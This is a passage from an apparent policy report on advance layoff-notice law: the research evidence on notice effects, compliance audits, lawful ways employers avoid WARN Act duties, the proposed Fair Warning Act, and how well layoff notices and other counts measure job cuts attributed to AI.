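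Pay in lieu of notice under the U.S. WARN Act gives workers money but no chance to look for a new job while still employed. Sending them home but keeping them on the payroll may work better, because they can still tell other employers that they have a job. The Swedish study doesn't show whether that is enough, or whether people also benefit from the contacts and routine of going to work.

### The older North American studies

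Much of the American research on notice uses the Displaced Worker Survey, in which government interviewers ask people about jobs they have recently lost. Using the first survey, from January 1984, Ehrenberg and Jakubson found that notice made people more likely to move straight into another job, especially white-collar men whose workplace had closed. Among people who did become jobless, notice had no effect on how long they were out of work. It also had no effect on later pay, except for white-collar women who lost their jobs in layoffs. Addison and Portugal (1987) used the same survey but looked only at plant closings, and found that people with notice were jobless for about 35 percent less time.

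These results are hard to trust because interviewers asked in a single question whether people had received advance notice *or* expected to lose their jobs. Someone who had watched orders fall for a year and spent that year looking for work counted as having had notice. Ehrenberg and Jakubson's *Why WARN* reports that in 1988, when interviewers first asked about written notice separately, about 58 percent of people said yes to the broad question, but only 20 percent had received anything in writing. More than half of those who said how much written notice they got had received less than two months. The early studies therefore mostly measured the benefit of expecting a layoff.

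The other difficulty is that, before the WARN Act, employers usually decided for themselves whether to warn workers. An employer that expected its workers to leave early would not warn them, so studies of employers that did give notice would find few early departures. Weber and Taylor (1963) found few in 32 plant closings. Ehrenberg and Jakubson found no sign that the most productive workers left first, but this is weak evidence about employers that the law requires to give notice.

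Selection can also make notice look harmful. Holen, Jehn and Trost (1981) followed 9,500 workers from 42 closed plants and found that those who had received notice lost more earnings than those who had not, possibly because employers gave notice mainly where workers' prospects were worst.

In *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness* (1992), Ruhm used the better survey questions from 1988 and tried to correct for employers' choices about giving notice. Long written notice slightly raised workers' chance of avoiding joblessness but did not shorten it on average. After the correction, notice reduced joblessness by two to five working days, much less than earlier studies had found. The reductions were clearer for women, non-white workers, heads of households and people in areas with high unemployment.

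Two years later, Ruhm got a different result for pay. In *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings* (1994), workers who had received the amount of notice the WARN Act now requires earned about 10 percent more three to five years after losing their jobs. The difference didn't arise because employers warned the strongest candidates, since they had tended to warn people who could expect lower pay in their next job. Ruhm was still unsure that notice had caused it. In Sweden, where the comparison was much cleaner, the wage gain had disappeared after two years.

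Canada had compulsory notice well before the United States, which gave researchers a way around some of these problems. *Mandatory Notice and Unemployment* (Jones and Kuhn, 1995) used records of permanent layoffs from the Ontario Ministry of Labour. In the raw data, people with more notice were unemployed for much less time, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and compared notice only between companies. A short notice period made people noticeably more likely to avoid a brief spell of unemployment, but even a very long one did little to reduce long-term unemployment.

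Friesen (1997), in *Mandatory Notice and the Jobless Durations of Displaced Workers*, found that Canadian notice laws for large layoffs shortened joblessness for people whose plants had closed. The study compared workers by the notice the law entitled them to, not the notice they got, so employers' choices could not distort the result.

The differences between these studies are smaller than they look from the headline figures. The largest benefits come from surveys that did not separate notice from workers' own expectation of losing their jobs, and from employers that gave notice voluntarily. When researchers corrected for this, the effect on joblessness shrank to days in the United States and to short spells in Ontario. Sweden's larger effects came from much longer notice, given to people who had often been with the same employer for years.

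### What the WARN Act did for workers

There is little evidence on whether the WARN Act itself helped workers. For years economists had a reason not to look for any, because Addison and Blackburn (1994) found no increase in displaced workers reporting at least 30 days' written notice in the first three years after the Act took effect. If the law had not produced more notice, it could hardly have improved anyone's chances of finding work.

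The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) extended the same series and found that Addison and Blackburn had stopped too early to see the rise in notice. The share of displaced workers with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–91 to about 20 percent in 1992–93, and it stayed near that level until 2022. The increase happened across the country at about the same time, as one would expect from a federal law.

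*Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) links about 16,000 WARN notices from five states to wage records to study how notice affects workers. The researchers planned to compare workers just above and just below the Act's size thresholds. Their slides from January 2024 list worker outcomes as future work. The abstract for the same talk, on the American Economic Association's conference page, says that notice improves employment and earnings, but "improves" is in brackets, apparently as a placeholder until the result was final.

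Fallick and colleagues estimate that WARN notices cover only about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs and discharges. Even if notice greatly helped the workers who received it, the Act could do little for displaced workers as a whole.

The most recent American evidence comes from state laws. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) uses data on 17,086 displaced workers from 1993 to 2019, when seven states, including California, New York and New Jersey, adopted their own notice laws. A state law raised the share of displaced workers who got at least 30 days' written notice by about four percentage points. The gain was larger in states whose laws applied to smaller employers.

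Malik and Rabier then used the new laws to estimate how notice affected the people who received it. The standard statistical method implied that long notice cut the chance of joblessness by more than 70 percentage points, which they rejected as implausible. The state laws had changed too few people's notice to support a reliable estimate. A second method, which focused on workers who got notice only because of the law, gave a reduction of about five points, or six for joblessness lasting more than a week. The reduction was about nine points for workers with no more than a high school education and about seven for non-union workers. The estimated effects on pay and length of unemployment were small and imprecise.

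Suppose 90 customer support workers lose their jobs. In Malik and Rabier's data, 89 percent of workers without long notice were jobless for some time, which would be about 80 of the 90. With at least 30 days' notice, the share would be five percentage points lower, or about 75 workers. Those 75 would still have a gap between jobs, and the study offers little evidence that notice would shorten it.

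The laws themselves help even less, because most displaced workers get no extra notice from them. Of 1,000 people who lose their jobs in a state with a new law, about 41 would get long notice because of it, and about two of those would avoid a jobless spell as a result. But the Cleveland Fed found no visible increase in notice in three large states whose laws widened coverage, though the samples for single states were small.

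The bills in New Jersey, Minnesota and New York would require 90 days' notice, but none of these studies measures what workers gain when notice goes from 60 days to 90. Malik and Rabier compare notice of 30 days or more with less than that, while the Swedish workers already had more than six months' notice. New York's 2009 law could provide a test. The Cleveland Fed found that typical notice there rose from about 60 days to about 90, but it did not track what happened to the workers afterward.

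### Whether the results carry over to shrinking occupations

All this evidence comes from ordinary layoffs, in which one employer cuts jobs while others in the same field are still hiring. Supporters of AI notice laws worry that most employers could cut the same kind of job within a few years. Notice might then help workers less.

Before the WARN Act took effect, Ehrenberg and Jakubson raised the possibility that notice helps the workers who receive it without increasing total employment. If displaced workers compete for a fixed number of vacancies, those with notice fill them first and those without it lose out. Studies that compare individual workers can't detect this, because the person who lost the vacancy may look like an ordinary worker without notice. In that case, the studies would also overstate the benefits of notice.

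There is little evidence on how notice affects employment across whole areas, and it is mixed. Folbre, Leighton and Roderick (1984) studied closings of large plants in Maine between 1971 and 1982. When employers gave at least a month's notice, local unemployment rose less in the month of the closing, but the local labour force also shrank, so some people may have moved away or stopped looking for work. Edward Lazear's 1987 study of 23 countries over 29 years found no significant effect of notice laws on national employment.

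In a shrinking occupation, competition for the remaining vacancies is likely to be stronger than in these cases. If ten call centres in a city close within a year and all give 60 days' notice, no group of workers has a head start. Notice could still make the outcome fairer. Ehrenberg and Jakubson pointed out that unionised, better-paid workers were more likely to receive voluntary notice, so a legal requirement could give other workers a better chance at the remaining jobs.

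The wage gains may also be harder to repeat. In Sweden, they came from people who used the notice period to move directly into a better job. Inconclusive evidence also suggested that longer notice made people less likely to change occupation or industry. If part of the benefit came from finding a similar job elsewhere, a support worker whose occupation is disappearing would not get that part. The Ontario finding is also discouraging because long notice did little to prevent long-term unemployment, the main risk in a shrinking occupation.

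Ruhm, by contrast, found that notice reduced joblessness more in areas with high unemployment, so it may be most useful when jobs are scarce. But high local unemployment differs from a shrinking occupation, because people can leave a depressed town and stay in the same line of work.

Malik and Rabier found that less educated and non-union workers gained most, which is also encouraging because many clerical and call centre workers have no union or degree. Customer service representatives were among the most common occupations in their sample, but Malik and Rabier did not report results by occupation. Their data also end in 2019, before employers could replace support staff with today's AI systems. The effect on workers without a college education rests on few states, and Malik and Rabier advise caution about its size.

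In the Swedish figures, longer notice brought gains equal to 1.16 months' pay and costs of 0.87 months. If AI made job searching during the notice period a quarter less productive and the costs stayed the same, the gains would roughly equal the costs, and longer notice would no longer increase production. Workers would still be better off, but at the employer's expense.

Notice might also cost employers more when AI replaces workers. In Sweden, people on notice did about two-thirds of their usual work. If an AI system is already answering customers when the notice period begins, the support staff may have nothing to do. The employer would lose the whole output of the extra 1.3 months, which is more than the 1.16 months' pay gained, even before counting any cost of delay.

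An employer can avoid most of this waste by giving notice while it is still testing the system and needs its staff to handle customers. The timing of notice may therefore matter as much as its length. Giving 90 days' notice that ends when the chatbot is ready costs the employer much less than giving 60 days' notice that starts then, and workers get more time to look for new jobs.

The model also suggests that delay would be less of a problem with AI. Employers put off layoffs mainly when the work has lost only a little of its value, but a chatbot that does the job for a small fraction of the cost removes most of that value. The company then has a strong reason to end the jobs as soon as the law allows.

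To be useful, a notice also has to contain something workers don't know. Staff who have spent months correcting a chatbot's answers may have already guessed that they will be replaced and started looking for work, as many factory workers had in the 1980s. A formal notice would help them less than it would help someone whose employer tested the system quietly. But they may not know how AI is affecting the wider occupation, and may look in the wrong place by searching for another support job. A notice listing the tasks AI is taking over could redirect their search. The studies tested only whether workers got notice and how far in advance, not the effect of what it said.

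Severance may help workers who have to change occupation more than the Swedish results imply. They need money to live on while they train, and the longer job search that severance allowed in Sweden could benefit them. This strengthens the case for paid retraining, which Minnesota's bill would combine with notice, although nobody has yet measured how that combination affects workers replaced by AI.

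California's labelled notices could start to fill the gap. If researchers link them to wage records, as Fallick and colleagues did with ordinary WARN notices, they could compare workers replaced by AI with workers who lost similar jobs for other reasons. They could see how many in each group found work in the same occupation and how much pay they lost. The notices would not cover small job cuts, and any results before 2028 could include at most a few months of earnings.

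## How often employers give notice, and how they avoid it

Two official audits found that many laid-off workers got no notice. The WARN Act leaves out most large layoffs, and employers often filed no notice even when the Act seemed to require one. Employers can avoid giving notice in several ways. Most are lawful, and some are especially well suited to a company that is replacing staff with AI.

### What the audits found

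The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, first checked the Act using records from 1990. *Dislocated Workers* (Morra, 1993), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, gives the results for 11 states. Employers with at least 100 workers had made 650 non-seasonal layoffs of 50 or more people. The Act required no notice for 415 of these, or 64 percent, usually because the layoff affected less than a third of the workforce. One manufacturer laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers without having to notify them. The auditors also found 149 closures that did seem to require notice, and in 54 percent of these the employer had filed none with the state.

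GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) covered the whole country, using data for 2001.

| 2001 | Layoffs | Closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large cuts | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Cuts that appeared to require notice | 948 (13%) | 1,026 (82%) | 1,974 (24%) |
| Share of those with a notice on file | 26% | 46% | 36% |

Only about one in twelve large job cuts both required advance notice and had a notice on file. GAO also estimated that 68 percent of the notices states received arrived on time, at least 60 days before the cut.

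These figures probably make employers look worse than they were. The auditors could not contact the companies, so they could not tell which ones had a valid exception. They matched notices to layoffs by employer name and state, so they could have missed notices filed under another company name. Some employers had paid workers instead of warning them. The auditors also treated 1,120 cuts as outside the Act, mostly because they did not know how many workers the employer had, so the Act may have covered more than 24 percent. Employers filed 5,349 notices that year, far more than the Act seemed to require, so some were warning workers when they didn't have to.

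Employers that avoid giving notice often say they fear staff will leave early or damage the business. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice, and 17 said some workers had resigned afterward. Only two called this a hardship, and two reported sabotage. In the earlier audit, 29 percent of the employers surveyed said productivity fell after the notice.

An employer that ignores the Act runs little risk, because only a lawsuit can enforce it. Morra knew of 66 suits by the end of 1992. Workers hesitated to pay a lawyer for a claim worth two months' wages at most, and local officials worried that suing would make their town look hostile to business. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993) suggested that Congress consider letting the Labor Department enforce the Act, but Congress has never given the department that power.

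### Newer measurements

The 1990 figures come from the Act's first full year, when many employers did not yet understand it. A third of those GAO surveyed were unclear about its provisions or unaware of them. Cleveland Fed survey data show long written notice becoming much more common in 1992–93. The bank suspects that unfamiliarity with the Act, along with doubts about enforcement, delayed its effect. That delay does not explain the widespread gaps the 2003 audit found.

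More recent studies mostly measure how early employers file their notices. *WARNing* (2025), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that employers filed just over 60 percent of 2024 notices at least 60 days ahead, compared with 13 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Many other notices carry the same date as the layoff. In Alabama, most notices since 1998 have given less than 60 days, according to an analysis by the news site AL.com cited in Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025).

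Fallick and colleagues also used their matched records to check whether the announced layoffs happened. Their preliminary results suggest that notice periods largely complied with the law, but that many employers then cut fewer jobs than they had announced, so some workers were warned of layoffs that never happened.

All these studies start from notices, so they miss employers that never filed one. Identifying those employers requires a separate list of layoffs, and in 2013 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped compiling the list GAO used. GAO's 36 percent is still the best national estimate of compliance, although it covers 2001.

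In 2007 The Blade, a newspaper in Toledo, Ohio, reviewed 226 WARN Act lawsuits filed since 1989. Judges had dismissed 118, and workers had won or settled the other 108, according to testimony to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In dozens of those 108 cases, workers received only a small part of what they thought they were owed. The newspaper counted cases, so the number of workers who recovered money is unknown. Suits are now more common. Bloomberg Government counted more than 200 that cited the Act in the year to December 2025, although some mentioned it only in passing.

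### Small cuts and staged cuts

The simplest way to avoid giving notice is to keep a layoff below the threshold, which is legal. In 2001 the one-third rule alone exempted 3,210 layoffs, affecting about 415,000 workers, from the Act.

An employer can also divide a large cut into small rounds, but federal law limits this. If rounds at one site are each too small to require notice, the employer must add together all those that fall within any 90-day period. If the total reaches the threshold, it owes notice to everyone in those rounds, unless it proves that the rounds had separate and distinct causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. According to the law firm Poyner Spruill, rounds that serve a single purpose, such as one restructuring, count together. In 2000 a federal appeals court added together two groups that a Louisiana hospital had laid off within 90 days, which brought the total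 to at least 50.

Under the rule, a larger layoff can leave more people without notice. GAO gives the example of a company with 150 employees. If it lays off 20 people three times within 90 days, all 60 are entitled to notice. If the third round is 60 people, that round requires notice by itself, and the 40 people in the first two rounds are not entitled to any.

Layoff rounds more than 90 days apart do not count together, even if they are all part of one plan. The law firm Parker Poe states its view of the practice in the title of *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs to Avoid Notice*.

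Suppose a company has 300 full-time employees in one office in Texas, which has no notice law of its own. Half of them answer customers. The company plans to replace 120 of these 150 people with an AI system and keep 30 for difficult cases, so it is not shutting down the department. Two schedules have very different results:

- **Three rounds of 40, on 1 February, 1 March and 1 April 2027.** Each round is below 50, but together they remove 120 people within 90 days, which is 40 percent of the office. The company owes all of them 60 days' notice, and the first group should have had it by 3 December 2026.
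- **Two rounds of 60, on 1 February and 1 June 2027.** The rounds are 120 days apart, so the company doesn't add them together. The first removes 20 percent of the office and the second 25 percent of those who remain. Neither reaches a third, and no federal notice is due.

If the workers earn $1,000 a week, the second schedule costs about $1.03 million, because it keeps 60 of them for four more months. That is as much as the company would owe in back pay if it dismissed all 120 on 1 February without notice. Waiting saves money only if the second group has useful work in the meantime, as it would if the company were moving customers to the AI system in stages. In California, the company would have to give notice of both rounds because each involves more than 50 workers.

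### Separate sites and remote staff

The Act counts job losses at each site separately, so a company whose sites really are separate can legally cut a thousand jobs across the country without notifying most of the people affected. In April 1991 the air cargo company Emery Worldwide laid off about 950 employees at more than 20 terminals. About 55 workers from two Pittsburgh terminals sued and won a settlement after more than two years. Most of the others had no claim because their terminals were too small, according to an article from The Blade's series that Olsson (2007) reposted as *Reform overdue, WARN Act critics say; worker advocates look to eliminate flaws*.

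Remote work makes it harder to define a site. The Act doesn't mention remote staff. Labor Department rules written for travelling workers, such as salespeople, count them at their home base, or at the site that assigns their work or receives their reports. If that rule applies to people working from home, 80 support workers who report to one office count as working at that office. If each home is a separate site, none of them would be entitled to notice. The result depends partly on who manages the workers and from where, so an employer that treats remote staff as outside the Act takes a legal risk. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit in Detroit, told Bloomberg Government that complaints about missing notice often come from remote workers and people in the tech industry.

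### Contractors

A client can lawfully end its contract with an outside call centre or a freelancer without giving notice. The call centre may owe its own staff notice, but a client's sudden departure can excuse it from giving any. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court excused General Dynamics, a defence contractor, from giving notice because it had no reason to think that the government would probably cancel a major contract. Workers at a supplier can therefore lose their jobs to a client's AI system without notice from either company.

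### Pay, waivers and arbitration

Pay in lieu of notice is common, and GAO found that the Act does not rule it out. Workers get their wages, but the state is less likely to reach them with job search help before they leave. The cost to the employer depends on its location. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question award back pay only for working days, about 42 in a 60-day period. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, awards pay for all 60 days. For someone earning $200 a day, that is $12,000 instead of $8,400.

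An employer can also offer severance to workers who sign away their claims under the WARN Act. Courts generally accept such a waiver if the worker signed voluntarily. One appeals court held in 2000 that a waiver need not mention the Act, so workers may give up a right they have never heard of. But the severance may be worth more than the claim, and workers get it without suing.

Arbitration clauses work differently because workers sign them when they are hired, long before a layoff. Workers keep their legal claims but agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. The clauses often require each worker to do so individually, which prevents a lawyer from combining hundreds of small claims into one case worth bringing. Such clauses are generally lawful. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut about half its staff, five former employees sued over the lack of notice (*Cornet v. Twitter*).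 In January 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco sent them to individual arbitration because of agreements they had signed.

### Employers with no money

Some failing companies have a lawful excuse. *Trucking Business Avoids WARN Act Liability as a "Faltering Company"* (National Law Review, July 2026) describes one that relied on the exception for firms seeking money to stay open. An appeals court held in 1999 that a bankrupt company that is only winding up is no longer an "employer" under the Act. Other failing companies break the law but have no money left to pay their workers. Bankruptcy courts have disagreed about how much priority workers should have over other creditors.

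National Machinery, which made equipment for producing nuts and bolts in Tiffin, Ohio, closed on 28 December 2001 after its banks cut off its funding. It gave most of its 549 workers no notice, and many learned of the closure from the newspaper. The Blade's *Tiffin workers discover limits of WARN Act* (2007) reports that the family that had sold the company for $98 million in 1998 bought it back for $16 million through a new company, which took the factory, machines and customers but not the debts. The new company hired nearly 240 people, many of them former employees, and owed nothing to the former employees it did not hire.

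The workers sued the old company and its majority owner, Citicorp Venture Capital, for at least $4,000 each. Citicorp argued that it was not their employer because it had not made the company's business decisions. In 2004 the two sides settled for $375 per worker before tax. Seventy-four workers wrote to the judge to object. He called the settlement a "pittance" but approved it because he thought they could not do better under the law.

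### The routes that suit AI

The Act's exceptions rarely help employers that plan to replace staff with AI, but these employers usually have time to shrink their workforces without a large layoff.

The most obvious way to avoid giving notice is to stop filling vacancies. In 2002 an appeals court rejected a claim against the telemarketing company TeleSpectrum because the workers could not show that 50 people had lost their jobs, not counting those who had quit. Many support teams lose staff quickly. If 30 percent of the Texas company's 150 support workers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have about 74 left after two years without dismissing anyone.

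At that rate, the company would need about four and a half years to get down to 30 support workers by attrition alone. It can go faster by combining attrition with a layoff. Suppose it leaves vacancies unfilled for one year, during which 45 support workers leave and the office shrinks to 255 people. The company can then lay off 75 support workers on a single day, because 75 is only 29 percent of 255. It has removed 120 jobs in a year without owing anyone federal notice, which it would have owed to all 120 workers if it had dismissed them at the start.

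Ending contracts is even faster. A bank can move its outsourced customer calls to an AI system as soon as the contract allows. If the supplier depended on the bank, it may fail, leaving its workers with a claim against a company with no assets, like National Machinery.

Employers could also spread out layoffs caused by AI, because they often introduce it one task at a time. An employer might automate billing questions in January and refunds in March, then argue that each layoff had its own cause. That argument should fail if both steps were part of one plan to automate support. It would be more likely to succeed if different managers had bought unrelated systems for separate departments.

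An employer can use any of these methods in good faith. A manager who leaves posts empty to avoid dismissing people may be treating staff better than one who gives 60 days' notice and then dismisses them all.

### What the Fair Warning Act would change

The Fair Warning Act, H.R. 5761, which House Democrats introduced in 2025, would close many of these gaps. According to Law and the Workplace, a blog by employment lawyers at Proskauer, the bill would require 90 days' notice and apply to employers with at least 50 workers, including part-timers, or a payroll of at least $2 million. It would abolish the one-third rule. Ten job losses at one site within 90 days would require notice, as would five in a closing or 250 across the whole company.

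| Way of avoiding notice | Lawful now? | Under the Fair Warning Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting less than a third of a site | Yes | Notice due from 10 people |
| Rounds more than 90 days apart | Yes | Only rounds of nine or fewer escape |
| Spreading cuts over small sites | Yes | Notice due from 250 people company-wide |
| Treating remote staff as outside any site | Disputed | Remote staff count at the site they work with |
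| Ending a supplier's contract | Yes | Client may owe notice if it has enough control over the supplier |
| Pay in lieu of notice | Not forbidden | Not clearly banned, but likely to cost more |
| Severance for a waiver | Yes, if voluntary | Only in a settlement negotiated by a lawyer or union |
| Arbitration clauses | Generally yes | Banned for these claims, if courts agree |
| Having no money to pay | Only if an exception applies | Parent companies and affiliates may have to pay |
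| Attrition and unfilled posts | Yes | No change |

Both of the Texas company's schedules would require notice, and so would the layoff of 75 after a year of attrition. The company could still lay off nine people every three months without notice, but at that pace it would take more than three years to lay off all 120.

The bill would also let workers recover up to 90 days' back pay, plus another 30 days' pay as damages. For someone earning $1,000 a week, the maximum would rise from about $8,600 to about $17,100, counting only the working days in each period. An employer might still prefer to pay rather than give notice.

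The arbitration ban is less certain. Proskauer's lawyers think that unless Congress clearly states that the new law prevails, the ban would probably conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes arbitration agreements enforceable. They expect early lawsuits over this.

For workers like those at National Machinery, the most useful change would be the wider definition of an employer. It covers parent companies with enough control over the business, which common ownership or financial control could help to prove. Citicorp would have found it harder to argue that it owed nothing. The new company that bought the factory might still have avoided liability, because it bought the business only after the closure.

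The bill's main weakness on AI is that it covers only people who lose their jobs. The Texas company would still not have to report the 45 posts it left empty, and it could shrink its support staff to 30 through attrition alone without giving notice.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It had no Republican cosponsors in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Sherrod Brown proposed a similar overhaul in 2007, a day after The Blade's series began. It would have required 90 days' notice and had the Labor Department enforce the law. The House passed a related bill that October, but neither became law.

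## Whether notices can show how many jobs AI replaces

New York was the first state to ask employers on its layoff form whether automation played a part, and in the first year none said it had. Over much the same period, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced job cuts, attributed about 5 percent of them to AI. For 2026, it attributes 21 percent to AI. Researchers need to explain the gap between the two sources before they can use layoff notices to measure AI's effect on jobs.

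### New York's checkbox

Governor Hochul announced the question in January 2025, and the state labor department added it to the form in March. Employers must indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Those that tick the box then select the technology responsible from a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

By early 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None of the notices listed AI as a reason. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices and have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Employers instead cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, a sale of the business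 or relocation.

The result was the same in May 2026, when National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reviewed the first year. Giella still cited only that first-year result in December, so an employer may have ticked the box after the first year without anyone reporting it. Neither article mentions the state checking answers or penalising employers for wrong ones.

It isn't clear that the state could penalise anyone. The legislature never added the question to New York's WARN Act, so employers may doubt that they have to answer it. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, but other lawyers have complained from the start about the lack of instructions. Clark and Foreman noted in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that the plan included no guidance on how to present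 the information. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until the state provides guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

The form also misses job cuts too small to require a notice. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the nurses' union at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx blamed an AI system for the loss of 12 nursing jobs. New York requires notice only when at least 25 jobs are lost, so the hospital did not have to fill in the form.

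### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles its monthly count of job cuts from state labor departments' layoff data as well as companies' announcements. It began recording AI as a reason in 2023 and had attributed 71,825 cuts to AI by the end of 2025, according to its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). It attributed another 142,393 to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

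Those are planned cuts, and some of them are years away. CME Group, which publishes a guide to economic statistics, warns that the report doesn't separate short-term cuts from long-term ones. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the industry's highest total since at least 2012 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that consumer products makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". Many of these jobs still exist, and some of the cuts may never happen, as is true even of some cuts in WARN notices.

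The monthly figures also vary widely because a few large announcements dominate them. Challenger counted only about 140 AI cuts in December 2025. Its total for 2026 was 112,713 when Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) appeared in mid-October, and the reports for the next two months added almost 30,000.

The rise in AI's share from about 5 percent to 21 percent also exaggerates the change because total announced cuts fell by 41 percent, from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same period of 2026. The total fell largely because the federal government had made very deep cuts in 2025. If it had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been 12 percent. Even so, the number of cuts attributed to AI in 2026 was 2.6 times the 2025 number.

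Other counts differ widely. A Gallup poll published in June 2026 found that 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for losing their job. The layoff tracker SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoffs by 1 July 2026, and companies cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56 percent of them. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports both figures.

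| Source | Period | Who gives the reason | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York notices | March 2025 to early 2026 | Employer, to the state | None of 162 employers |
| Gallup | Published June 2026 | Laid-off worker | 1% of workers, as the main reason |
| Challenger | January to November 2025 | Employer, mostly in public | 5% of announced cuts |
| Challenger | January to November 2026 | Employer, mostly in public | 21% of announced cuts |
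| SkillSyncer | To 1 July 2026 | Employer, in public | 56% of layoffs, as one cause |

SkillSyncer counts a layoff of 50 people the same as one of 5,000, and it includes companies that mention AI as only one of several causes. Workers may not know why their employer cut their jobs, and Gallup noted that AI can prompt a wider reorganisation that nobody describes as an AI layoff. So the shares in the table can't simply be averaged.

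### What Block told investors and the states

On 26 February 2026, Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote that "intelligence tools" together with "smaller and flatter teams" had made a new way of working possible. He also blamed AI for the cuts in a letter to shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that the share price jumped by more than 20 percent.

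Block's notices to state governments contain much less. WARNTracker's *47 WARN Layoff Notices for Block from Jan 2024 to Apr 2026* lists two for this layoff. One covers 61 remote workers in Colorado, whose jobs were to end on 28 April, and the other covers 83 workers in Arizona. Together they cover 144 people, less than 4 percent of the total. The records include the number of workers, the place and the dates, but no reason. A second tracker, *US WARN layoff notices*, has the same two notices and lists the Colorado layoff's type as "Not Specified".

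WARNTracker shows no California notice for this layoff, although Block is based in the state and reported 240 job losses there in March 2025. A 40 percent cut would very likely have passed California's threshold of 50 workers, so the tracker may have missed a filing. Some of the other jobs were overseas, and the remaining states may each have had too few remote staff to require notice. WARNTracker lists no notice from New York either, so the best-known AI layoff in the country was apparently not reported to the only state asking about AI at the time.

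Observers also disagree about whether AI was the real reason for Block's job cuts. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the suspicion that Block was presenting ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress, a practice called AI-washing. The consultancy Oxford Economics has argued that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs when they had hired too many people. The economist Anton Korinek took Block's explanation more seriously, telling Fortune (2026) that AI had improved rapidly in the preceding months and that competition might push other companies to follow Block.

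Dorsey's statement is consistent with both views, since a company can remove layers of management without any AI. After those public statements, Block could hardly leave the label off a California notice under SB 951, but it would still have to choose how many jobs to put under it.

### Why employers give different answers

One explanation for New York's zero is that AI had replaced very few people by then. An August 2025 New York Fed survey of firms in the region supports this, as very few reported laying anyone off because of AI. Some had scaled back hiring, and firms were more likely to retrain staff than to lay them off. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, cites New York's result as evidence that AI is not replacing software engineers on the scale that layoff announcements suggest.

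A rough calculation shows the limits of this explanation. Suppose each of the 162 employers had the same chance of having cut jobs mainly because of AI. If that chance was 1 percent, close to Gallup's figure, the probability that none did is 0.99¹⁶², or about 20 percent, so a zero would not be surprising. If it was 5 percent, Challenger's share for 2025, the probability is 0.95¹⁶², or about 1 in 4,000. Five percent is too high, because a few big companies made most of Challenger's AI cuts and the share of employers involved must be lower than the share of jobs. Even so, AI would have had to be a rare cause of large layoffs in New York for every form to be accurate.

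New York also set a low threshold by asking whether technology had contributed to the job losses, not whether it was the main reason. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group told California legislators that no New York notice had attributed job losses "solely" to AI. That wording makes the result sound less surprising than it is, because every employer in effect denied that automation had played any part. The notices involved 28,300 jobs over a year in which many large companies were adopting AI, so some of those answers were probably wrong.

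The vague wording could explain part of this. Some employers might not consider a chatbot "automation", or might assume that the state wanted to know only about layoffs caused entirely by automation. Others may have left the box blank because they thought it was optional.

Fear of bad publicity could account for more. Bloomberg Law predicted this problem in *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025), before the checkbox existed. Companies sometimes change their account depending on the audience. In early 2024 the chief executive of UPS, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024). Investors reward efficiency, but a union or a mayor may respond to the same statement by campaigning against the company.

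This incentive also inflates Challenger's count. The evidence most often cited is a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the résumé website Resume.org. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that 59 percent of the managers said their company emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

That number deserves little weight. Resume.org is a commercial site with an interest in striking results, and hiring managers often don't know how executives decided on a layoff or worded its announcement. The question also combined layoffs with hiring freezes, and a company that emphasises AI may be playing up a real cause rather than inventing one. The survey makes AI-washing more believable, but it doesn't show that 59 percent of the AI cuts in Challenger's count are spurious.

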